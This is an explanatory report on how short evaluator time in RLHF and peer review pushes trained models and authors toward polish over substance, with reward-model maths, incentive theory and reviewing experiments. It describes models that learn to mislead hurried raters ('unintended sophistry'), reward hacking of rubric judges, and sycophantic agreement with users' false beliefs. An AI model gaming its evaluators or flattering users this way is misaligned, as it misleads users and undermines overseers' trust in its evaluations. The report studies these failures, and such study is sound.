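# How limited evaluator time pushes trained models toward looking good over being good

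## How quick human judgements become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's opinions of their answers. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to write answers that score well on that prediction. The method suits tasks where people can't write down a formula for a good answer but can tell a good one from a bad one when they see both. However, telling them apart takes time, and evaluators often have only minutes.

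In a hypothetical case, a rater (a person who scores or compares AI outputs, for pay or as a user) has three minutes to choose between two long answers to a question about a 4,000-word document. One answer is correct but plain and a little clumsy. The other is wrong, but it has headings, a confident opening and several quotations from the document, one of which means the opposite in its original context. Reading the document at 250 words a minute would take her sixteen minutes, so she skims both answers, looks up a quotation or two and picks one. If she happens to look up the misleading quotation, she picks the correct answer. Otherwise, the wrong answer looks better in every way she can see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave their evaluators the same three minutes for questions about long passages.

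Headings, length and a confident tone are surface cues, which a reader can see without checking the work. The substance in this case is correctness, which the evaluation is meant to measure. The training data records only that the rater preferred the second answer, not what she checked or where she ran out of time.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. For each of many prompts, they sample two or more answers from the model and ask raters which they prefer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the comparisons for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose training method others copied, covered about 33,000 prompts. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win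 or loss before training, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

The next step turns wins and losses into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a hidden strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, gives the form used in RLHF:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

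The predicted split of judgements depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of judgements go to the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The scores come from the reward model, which is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number per answer. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred the answer, and as Lambert points out, both answers in a pair can be wrong. If 70% of raters prefer the polished answer in cases like the one above, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85 in its favour.

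Now the raters leave. The policy, which is the model in training seen as a rule for producing outputs, writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The full objective has a brake in it:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref, even when moving further would increase the reward. Developers need this penalty because the reward model's score is a proxy for quality. When training pushes the score too high, quality stops rising or even falls, which is called over-optimisation.

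### Who or what does the judging in 2026

Human comparisons now supply only part of the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two sources besides human feedback. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use an AI judge that applies the written criteria in a rubric one by one. These criteria are often specific to one prompt.

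*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes how one developer divided the work of scoring answers. The team used rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a model-based verifier for science and mathematics. For tasks with no checkable answer, it used a reward model trained on pairwise preferences, with a penalty to stop answers from growing longer. An AI judge with a rubric graded research reports.

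AI developers still use human judgements. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the company engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Experts also write rubrics, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes training on expert-written criteria that carried over to tasks the models had not seen. Experts then spend their time on the criteria rather than on each answer. The exact balance between human and AI judgements in the leading models is not public. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI one less than a cent, yet he reports that companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

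When an AI judge replaces a hurried human, the reward is still a proxy for quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the answers the model gave before training. The model had learned to satisfy the rubric. A gap between score and quality therefore does not by itself prove that evaluators lacked time.

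### Three rewards, and where time enters

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. R* is what developers actually want, such as a correct answer or a working program. Determining it usually takes experts with no time limit or a thorough set of tests. In their study, three to five people working without a time limit had settled the right answer to each reading question, and each programming problem had 34 tests on average. R-human is the judgement people give in the time they have. R-train is the reward used in training, normally the output of a reward model fitted to human judgements.

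In the opening case, R* is higher for the plain answer and R-human is higher for the polished one. Measuring R* takes too much time for developers to do it for every training example, and R-human comes from judgements made under a time limit. Time does not directly affect R-train. However much computing power a reward model uses, it still predicts what raters thought after three minutes.

Two gaps can open between these rewards, and they cause different problems. When R-train departs from R-human, the policy can find answers that the reward model overrates but any person would reject. Wen and colleagues cite an early summarisation model that scored well on word overlap with reference summaries but produced barely readable text. This kind of failure is a nuisance, but it is easy to see. When R-human departs from R*, the policy can find answers that fool both the reward model and people, so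 nobody rejects them. Wen and colleagues use the term "unintended sophistry" for cases where a model becomes more convincing when wrong although nobody trained it to mislead, and they observed it on two tasks. Short evaluation time mainly affects this second, less visible gap.

### What "time pressure" can mean

In this report, an evaluator is anyone who judges work. "Limited evaluator time" covers at least three conditions. Time per item is how many minutes of attention one piece of work gets, the deadline is how many days remain until the verdict is due, and the load is how many items one evaluator is assigned.

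A shorter deadline doesn't necessarily reduce the time a rater spends on each comparison. A rater with forty working hours and 800 comparisons has three minutes for each. If her load doubles, she must either halve the minutes or work eighty hours. But if her deadline is cut from two weeks to one and she works the same forty hours in that week, each comparison still gets three minutes. Similarly, a journal that asks for reviews in three weeks instead of six may get the same four hours of reading, sooner. An experiment that finds no harm from shorter deadlines therefore provides little evidence about what happens when raters have less time per comparison.

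RLHF data collection has deadlines. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers cannot wait longer because they want comparisons of answers from a recent version of the model they are training. The number of comparisons can also matter even without time pressure, because a person's preferences may shift over a long run of comparisons, while the reward model treats each one as independent.

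It is hard to check any of this in existing data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the available datasets contain prompts, answers, labels and often timestamps, but usually lack data on raters' time on task, breaks and workload.

### Guessing and leaning

Lack of time can make raters' choices more random or bias them towards polish. Suppose that 80% of careful raters would prefer the correct answer in some pair, but half of all raters run out of time. If those raters guess, the correct answer's share drops to 65%. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, but the correct answer still ranks higher, and collecting more comparisons makes that ranking more certain. If those raters instead always pick the more polished but incorrect answer, the correct answer's share drops to 40%, so the reward model ranks it lower, and collecting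 more comparisons reinforces the error.

Random error in the ratings averages out, at least in its effect on the ranking, but a bias that every rater shares remains however many ratings are averaged. Agreement between raters, a common quality check, doesn't reveal this bias, because raters who share it agree with each other.

A much smaller lean than the one in this example can still matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case where 20% of comparisons come from raters in an altered state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer one kind of answer. Across the whole dataset, this moves an even split to 53–47 and the fitted reward gap from 0 to about 0.12. At the theoretical optimum of the training objective, a reward gap multiplies the policy's odds of giving one answer over the other by e^(gap/β). If the policy starts out even between the two answers, then with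 β = 1 it reproduces the raters' 53–47 split. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3 and the split becomes 77–23.

Those numbers warrant some caution, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis about raters under psychological strain, with illustrative values, and nobody has measured the effect in a deployed model. Real training also stops short of the optimum. The algebra is the same whatever causes the lean, though, so it would fit haste as well as distress. Training would also amplify a real advantage in quality by exactly the same factor, as the optimiser is meant to, so any problem starts with the labels.

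Haste could make raters guess, which adds noise, or push their judgements in the same wrong direction, which adds bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback the reverse, which would suggest that haste mostly produces guessing. But he also lists known biases in human preference data, including preferences for length, certain formatting and flattery, and a tendency to choose based on an answer's opening. Raters who do not finish reading would be expected to show this last bias, although it could have other explanations. If raters are paid for their time, a fixed budget buys either many quick comparisons or fewer slow ones. Buying more quick comparisons is a sensible way to reduce the effect of guessing, but it does not correct a bias that raters share.

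### The chain, and why peer review bears on it

The worry that short evaluation makes models look good at the expense of being good is really a chain with three links:

1. With less time, evaluators rely more on surface cues.
2. The reward inherits that reliance.
3. Training amplifies it, so that outputs gain more in appearance than in substance.

Each of these steps can fail independently. Hurried evaluators might only guess more often, without favouring any particular cue. If developers know about a bias, they might correct for it before it reaches the reward, as the Step 3.5 Flash team tried to do with length. Amplifying a bias also does little harm while the cue accompanies real quality. If polished answers are correct more often, rewarding polish raises both polish and correctness until the policy learns to produce polish alone.

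Peer review provides evidence from outside AI on the first link. A referee has hours to judge an analysis that can take weeks to repeat. Authors see what gets accepted and write the next paper accordingly. Grant panels and examiners are in a similar position. Journals and funders also keep records, and they sometimes let researchers deliberately vary the review conditions.

The comparison with peer review gets weaker at the later steps of training. Nothing in peer review corresponds to fitting a reward model. Authors do adapt to referees, but they do so over years, and they have reputations to lose and often want to be right, whereas a policy is trained only on the score, which it receives tens of thousands of times in one run. Referees also give reasons, and an editor can overrule them. Because referees are usually more expert than raters, if hurried referees rely on surface cues, hurried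 raters probably do too. If hurried referees still judge well, that is much weaker evidence that raters do.

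## What models of evaluators with limited attention predict

If polished work has usually been better, a sensible evaluator who can't check much should count polish in an output's favour, and give it more weight when she has less time. Formal models let us calculate how much more weight, and show under what conditions rewarding polish stops being a concern.

### An evaluator with two cues

Suppose every output has a substance q and a surface polish s. Across a model's outputs before training, q and s each follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.5. An output that is one unit more polished than average is therefore half a unit better in substance, on average. The evaluator sees s at once but has to check the output to learn about q. Checking for t minutes gives her a result x, which equals q plus random error with variance 3/t. After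 one minute, the error has three times the variance of q, so x is a poor guide to substance, but after twelve minutes the error variance has fallen to 0.25.

Her best estimate combines what the polish suggests with what the check found. From s alone she would expect q to be 0.5s, and q varies around that value with variance 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The standard rule weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. That gives 4/3 for the guess from polish and t/3 for the check. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 4/(4 + t) and t/(4 + t), so

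estimate of q = (2s + t·x) / (4 + t)

With one minute this is 0.4s + 0.2x, and with twelve it is 0.125s + 0.75x.

If a policy is trained on these estimates and can raise surface and substance separately, with a penalty of half the square of each increase, it does best by raising each one until the marginal penalty equals its weight in the score. The increase in each therefore equals its weight.

| Minutes per item | Surface gain | Substance gain | Surface gain ÷ substance gain |
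|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

Substance rises in every row, so the model predicts that short checks waste effort on polish without making outputs worse. For the same total budget, a policy trained on one-minute estimates gains less than half as much substance as one trained on twelve-minute estimates.

The evaluator makes no mistake at the start. For outputs like those she has seen, no other way of combining her two pieces of information has a smaller average squared error. But the correlation she relies on describes outputs that nobody had trained to please her, and substance usually costs more to improve than polish does. If it costs four times as much, the one-minute policy still raises surface by 0.4 but raises substance by only 0.05. Before training, 0.4 more polish went with 0.2 more substance.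 Her scores now rise by 0.17 for work that is 0.05 better. (With equal costs the problem stays hidden. The gains of 0.4 and 0.2 happen to match the old correlation exactly, so her scores remain right on average while four fifths of the cost goes into polish.)

Adding more raters doesn't remove the bias toward surface. If a thousand people spend one minute each on the same output, their errors cancel and the average score approaches 0.4s + 0.2q, which still gives surface twice the weight of quality. Each rater discounts her own check because it is unreliable, and averaging the scores doesn't undo the discount. If twelve raters reported only what their one-minute checks found, and their errors were independent, they would together supply as much information as one twelve-minute check. However, a rater who has to say which answer is better reports her overall impression, which polish has already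 influenced.

The pull toward polish is stronger when polish is a more reliable cue. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the one-minute ratio from 2 to about 14. Training therefore puts the most effort into polish in the kind of work where polish used to be the best guide.

All these numbers are invented for convenience. The assumption that every minute of checking is equally useful is also doubtful. The rater in the opening case needed sixteen minutes just to read the document, so she may learn less in her first three minutes than the formula implies. Real people may also rely on polish more or less than the best rule would.

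### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

Economists have studied the same problem in pay contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, but critics prefer a flat salary because they expect teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing and focus on what the test covers.

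In the two-task version, the employer measures task 1 (basic skills) and can't measure task 2 (higher-order thinking). For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for measured performance is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is positive if effort on one task makes the other more costly, and negative if the tasks help each other. C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of task 2 rises. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.6, the best rate is 0.4. If the ratio is −0.6, because teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, the best rate is 1.6. The best reward for the measurable task therefore depends on how that reward affects the task that can't be measured. If the tasks compete strongly enough, the formula gives a negative rate.

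Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask why contracts for home remodelling so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. Suppose the job is worthless without some care that nobody can measure. If speed and care draw on the same attention, any bonus for speed leads the contractor to put all of that attention into speed, so the best contract is a fixed wage. This result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive.

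Unlike a worker who will put in some effort without incentive pay, a policy has only whatever substance earlier training put into the starting model. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is a large KL penalty, which prevents most of the possible gain along with the distortion. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention reducing the reward for the competing task, which a length penalty does in model training.

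Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the argument over to AI training. They divide quality into many dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only some, and give each dimension a distortion index:

D = λ · r/w + (1 − λ) for a covered dimension, and D = 1 − λ for an uncovered one

In this formula, r is the dimension's weight in the reward, w is the weight developers want it to have, and λ measures how much the reward, rather than the developers' real aims, drives the policy's behaviour. If λ is 0.8 and the reward gives length twice the weight developers want, the index is 1.8 for length and 0.2 for every uncovered dimension. Wang and Huang prove that a policy with a fixed budget of effort spends less on uncovered dimensions than the ideal split would give them. They also point out that developers, unlike ordinary employers, can compute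 r from the reward model before release, although they still have to ask experts or users about w.

They call reward hacking inevitable on this basis, but that claim is stronger than the proof supports. The proof compares the policy with an ideal allocation, and a policy can fall short of the ideal while improving on every dimension. The proof also treats each dimension as either covered or not, whereas extra time has a gradual effect. In the two-cue example, the weight on checked substance rises from 0.2 to 0.75 as evaluation time increases.

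### When a bias that raters share moves the policy

Raters can share a bias without the trained model picking it up. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false, but the central result holds for any property of an answer. When training pressure is light,

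change in the property ≈ pressure × covariance of the property with the reward

where the covariance runs over answers from the starting model, and pressure is 1/β in the KL-penalised objective given earlier. Training increases a property if, among the answers the model already gives, those with the property tend to score higher.

Applying this to the two-cue example changes the result somewhat. The one-minute reward, 0.4s + 0.2q, has a covariance of 0.5 with surface and 0.4 with substance, while the twelve-minute reward has covariances of 0.5 and 0.81. Surface therefore gains the same amount under both rewards, but substance gains only about half as much under the one-minute reward. The 2-to-1 ratio came from assuming that the policy can add polish by itself as easily as anything else. A KL penalty discourages answers that the starting model rarely gives, and since that model's polished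 answers tend to be sound, the two qualities rise partly together. Even a reward that measured only substance would raise surface half as much as substance, so growing polish doesn't prove that the reward is biased.

Shapira and colleagues give a condition for when human comparisons produce a reward that favours agreement with the user. They use pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, because only these pairs show which kind of answer raters prefer. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the fitted reward favours agreement on average exactly when this average log-odds is positive.

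Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without the reward favoring it. In a made-up example with polish instead of agreement, the polished wrong answer wins 60% of the time in 90% of pairs. In the other 10%, it contains an obvious blunder and wins only 1% of the time. The polished answers win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly disfavors them. If the raters are then hurried and miss many of the blunders, so that the 1% becomes 30%, the average rises to about +0.28 and the reward favors polish. This happens even though the raters like polish no more than before, because they miss many of the errors that used to outweigh it.

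How much training changes the policy also depends on the starting model. If that model almost always gives the correct answer whatever the user believes, it rarely agrees with a mistaken user, so training has few such answers to favour and a biased reward has little effect. Strong optimization pressure can have a different effect from light pressure because the optimum then depends on the highest-scoring answers, and a few rare answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction that the averages predict.

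Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken view. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the one with the highest score is kept. Increasing N made the selected answers more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the link from reward to behaviour, but it is not evidence about time, because the study did not vary how long raters had. The theory also assumes unlimited comparison data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum.

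### What over-optimisation adds

The best-known curves of a proxy going wrong date from 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model. Its labels trained smaller reward models, and policies optimised against those. At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score, and then it fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

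R = d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model

so it peaked at d = a/(2b) and was back where it began at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

The labels in that experiment contained no random error, since the answer with the higher gold-model score was always labelled as the better one. Gao and colleagues also showed that ordinary noise can't explain the fall in true quality. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, true quality keeps rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. When noise varies as much as quality does, half of each gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. Quality can fall only if the errors grow in the direction that optimisation pushes.

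*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But later work suggests that the rise and fall is not a general law. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that for a family of selection methods including best-of-N, true quality has at most one turning point, so it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. A proxy's errors can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

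The problem persists in current methods. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that, under several reward models, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as best-of-N draws more answers. Its remedy is to lower the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds over-optimisation in RLHF, direct preference training and selection among samples. It adds that an evaluator with better reasoning isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

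Most of this evidence uses a gold model in place of the human and measures how far R-train departs from R-human. Short evaluation creates a different gap, because a hurried rater's preference for polish would be part of the gold score itself. If a reward model predicted hurried raters perfectly, the gold curve would never turn down, and the policy would still learn polish. The GSM8K result is an exception because it counts correct answers.

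A newer scaling law does bear on time, indirectly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

with M the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained about 95–99% of the variation in peak gold scores. It held up when random error changed 33.6% of the labels, as one would expect if guessing by raters slows learning without misdirecting it.

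A gain that grows this slowly suggests that developers could collect fewer comparisons and give raters more time for each. Five thousand rater-hours are enough for 300,000 one-minute comparisons or 25,000 twelve-minute ones. Choosing the longer comparisons lowers √log M by about a tenth, but in the two-cue example it raises the weight on substance from 0.2 to 0.75. On these figures, the slower labels are a much better use of rater time. However, the calculation combines two models that were not designed to work together, and the fitted curves have an intercept, so the real loss from fewer comparisons could be larger. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

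### When evaluators and authors respond to each other

So far the evaluator's time has been fixed from outside. In peer review, it depends partly on what authors do. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, start with the authors. Reviewers properly check a share v of papers and judge the rest on appearances. An author who puts a fraction e of her effort into getting things right, and the rest into looking good, receives

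f(e) + (1 − v) · γ · (1 − e)

where f(e) is the return on real work, with each extra bit of effort returning less, and γ is how well polish pays when nobody checks. As v falls, the best e falls. It reaches zero when (1 − v)γ is at least as large as the return on the very first bit of real effort. For instance, let that first return be 1 and decline steadily to 0 at full effort, with γ = 1.25. If reviewers check everything, the author puts all her effort into substance. At half, she puts in 37.5%, and at a fifth, nothing.

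Scores can still correlate well with merit while this happens. By the formula of You and colleagues, if appearances mislead by as much as papers differ in merit, checking a fifth of the papers still leaves a correlation of 0.78 between score and merit. But a good correlation among existing papers is weak evidence of what authors now have reason to write. The same caution applies to a reward model that developers have validated only on answers from before training.

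Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, let the reviewers adapt as well. Authors choose between research designed to get accepted and exploratory research with less certain prospects. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on cheap signals of merit. Let x be the share of authors who aim at acceptance and y the share of proxy reviews. An author's advantage from aiming at acceptance is

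cost saved + value of acceptance × [(1 − y) · Δ_careful + y · Δ_proxy]

where each Δ is the difference in acceptance rate between the two kinds of paper under that kind of review. In the main example, acceptance-oriented work saves 0.1 in cost and acceptance is worth 1. Careful reviewers accept 45% of such papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and proxy reviewers do the reverse. The advantage comes to −0.1 + 0.4y, so aiming at acceptance pays once proxy reviews exceed a quarter of the total.

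A reviewer's advantage from proxy assessment is the time it saves, minus the value she places on accuracy and any other drawback of assessing this way. The time saved grows with her load. If acceptance-oriented work increases that load, the advantage rises with x, the share of authors who aim at acceptance. In the example, the advantage is −0.2 + 0.4x, which is positive when more than half of the authors aim at acceptance. Among both authors and reviewers, the more advantageous practice spreads.

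This produces two stable states. In one, everybody explores and reviews carefully. In the other, everybody aims at acceptance and reviews by proxy, and no one gains by changing alone. Which state a community reaches depends on its starting point. When authors and reviewers adapt at the same speed, 532 of the 1,681 starting points that Liu and colleagues tried lead to the careful state. Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both states, so publication counts can't distinguish them. The scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the careful state and 0.39 in the proxy state, but the careful state's is higher only because the example assumes that an accepted paper aimed at acceptance is worth 0.6 times as much as an accepted exploratory one. If it is worth 1.2 times as much, the proxy state has the higher value.

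The two states explain why a small reform may have no lasting effect. Suppose an outside body pays for careful review of a randomly chosen share a of papers. In a community that otherwise reviews only by proxy, the advantage of aiming at acceptance becomes −0.1 + 0.4(1 − a), which stays positive until a passes 0.75. Below that share, authors keep aiming at acceptance and the community doesn't change. A payment for careful reviewing has to exceed 0.2, the most a reviewer can gain from proxy assessment. Smaller measures can still help a community that is already near the boundary between the two states. A temporary payment can also be enough if it lasts until the community crosses that boundary.

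Liu and colleagues say that their parameters are illustrative, so their result doesn't show that conferences must audit three quarters of their papers. The more general point is that a threshold arises because each group's bad practice makes the other's more rewarding. The two-cue example lacks that link, so it has no threshold, and every extra minute of checking helps a little.

RLHF could develop such a loop. If answers grow longer and more polished while the time per comparison stays at three minutes, evaluators check a smaller share of each answer, and the reward shifts further towards polish. But lock-in seems a smaller danger for RLHF than for a scientific field, because a developer can change the time or the instructions in the next weekly batch. No one can do the same for a field's thousands of independent authors and reviewers.

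### Where the predicted shift should fail

The shift disappears if the policy can't raise the surface cue without raising substance. A policy can easily add a confident tone to a wrong answer, but the practical way to make a program visibly pass a thorough set of tests is to write a working program. In the two-cue example, if improving substance were the only way to improve polish, the weight on s would reward substance too, and the evaluator could safely judge in seconds. Most cues are harder to fake than tone and easier to fake than test results, and a policy may fake them in ways that earlier authors never found worth the effort.

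Faster checking also removes most of the effect. If the error variance in the example were 0.3/t instead of 3/t, an evaluator with one minute would give surface a fifth of the weight she gives her check, instead of twice the weight. In the model of You and colleagues, the incentive to polish disappears once reviewers can check every paper. The number of minutes therefore means little without knowing how long the work takes to check, since three minutes may be ample for a sum but useless for a long passage.

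In the remaining case, raters' errors point in different directions and can cancel. If half of the raters overvalue length and the other half undervalue it equally, the reward model learns almost no preference for length, though the labels may be noisier. Having raters work independently doesn't guarantee this because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, people who never influence each other can still all lean the same way. Differences in personal belief might cancel more easily. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy comes partly from raters favouring answers that match their own views, which would be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers than when someone else does.

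The reliance on polish in the two-cue example is harder to cancel out than differences in taste. Every rater has read a lot of writing in which careful presentation went with careful content, so each has reason to treat polish as a sign of good content when time runs short.

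## Experiments on what reviewers and grant panels reward

To test whether experts reward polish, researchers can make two versions of a piece of work that differ only in presentation and assign them to evaluators at random. Any systematic gap in the scores then comes from the presentation. Peer review suits this kind of experiment because the evaluators know the subject and judge such work regularly.

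### Padded reviews and edited papers

Some conferences grade the reviews they receive, for instance to give awards to good reviewers. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested whether padding a review raises its grade. They chose ten papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and one review of each. Then they wrote a longer copy of each review without adding any information. They restated each heading as an opening sentence, repeated the summary under strengths and weaknesses, spelled out the multiple-choice ratings in words and pasted in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

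All 458 evaluators had served at the conference as reviewers or meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewers, but none had handled these papers. Each got one paper with either the original review or the padded one, and rated the review's quality from 1 to 7. The originals averaged 3.73 and the padded copies 4.29. When different evaluators rated the two versions of a review, the padded copy scored higher 64% of the time, counting a tie as half.

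Evaluators also rated each review on four criteria, using five-point scales. Padding raised the rating for coverage most, by 0.83, perhaps understandably, since every box of the form now contained more text. It also raised the ratings for the reviewer's understanding of the paper (by 0.25) and the support for the review's claims (by 0.31), although it had changed neither.

Review length may normally be a reasonable cue. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which accepted articles with longer reviews were later cited more. An evaluator who trusts length could therefore be relying, like the evaluator in the two-cue example, on a correlation that held until somebody exploited it. Goldberg and colleagues did not vary the time per item, so we can't tell from their experiment whether evaluators rely on length more when they are short of time. The participants also knew they were in a study and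 that their scores had no consequences, so they may have checked less carefully than they would for a real award.

Authors in the study showed a larger bias than the one toward padding. They rated reviews of their own papers 1.41 points higher when the review recommended acceptance, in a comparison of 418 pairs of reviews matched on author, paper, length and the ratings other people gave them. Evaluators with no stake in the paper showed no strong trend of this kind. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who judge answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than outsiders would. Giving evaluators more time seems unlikely to reduce this bias.

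In *Writing matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2024) tested edits to the prose of economics papers that left the research unchanged. PhD students at New Zealand universities supplied 30 papers. Two professional editors spent a total of six hours on each, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. Thirty economists, all experienced referees, then each judged five original papers and the edited versions of five others, without knowing that any had been edited. A separate group of 18 writing experts rated the edited versions 0.60 standard deviations better written.

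The economists rated the edited papers 0.20 standard deviations higher for overall quality, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Their stated chance of accepting a paper for a conference rose by 8.4 percentage points, from about 59%, and their estimate of its chance of appearing in a good journal rose by 4.1 points. The gains look larger for papers that were badly written originally, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

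When the economists rated the writing itself, the edited versions gained about 0.20 standard deviations, the same as for the overall quality of the paper. The economists may therefore have mistaken some of the improvement in the prose for better economics. Both estimates are rough, though, because they rest on only 300 judgements.

Feld and colleagues asked for about eight minutes per paper, and the median economist took 4.5. That is close to the three minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed, and the authors point out that conference committees and journal editors often screen papers about as quickly. But every economist had the same instructions, so nobody knows whether an hour of reading would have shrunk the bonus for editing. (Lines and Ross work for the firm that did the editing, which has an interest in the result. They and Feld registered the experiment in advance and published the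 data.)

An older experiment found the reverse. In 1980, Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts rated the better-written versions lower, according to Feld and colleagues. Four papers is a small sample, and tastes in academic prose have changed since. Readers may also reward writing that resembles good work in their field, which in some fields is difficult to read. A model trained on those readers' judgements would learn to write obscurely.

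### Errors that reviewers miss

Researchers can plant errors in a paper and count how many of them reviewers report. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two of the eight.

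A larger trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, gave a similar result. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on 607 reviewers who were due to judge three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training between papers, either in person or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, concluded that training reviewers may slightly improve error detection.

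These counts probably make reviewers look worse than they are, because a reviewer who finds one fatal error has enough reason to reject the paper and may not list the others. But in the *BMJ* data, most reviewers who didn't reject a paper did not report the error reviewers caught most often. This was biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments that can make a useless treatment look effective. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported it, while among those who didn't reject, the figure was below 40% for every paper.

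The reviewers had not been especially rushed. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis that includes the *BMJ* trial, reports that reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes per paper with training and 109 without. Even with nearly two hours per paper, they did not report about two thirds of the major errors. Individual times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 70 minutes, but comparing slow reviewers with fast ones would not isolate the effect of time. Reviewers chose how long to spend, and a slow one may be more careful or may be reading outside her field.

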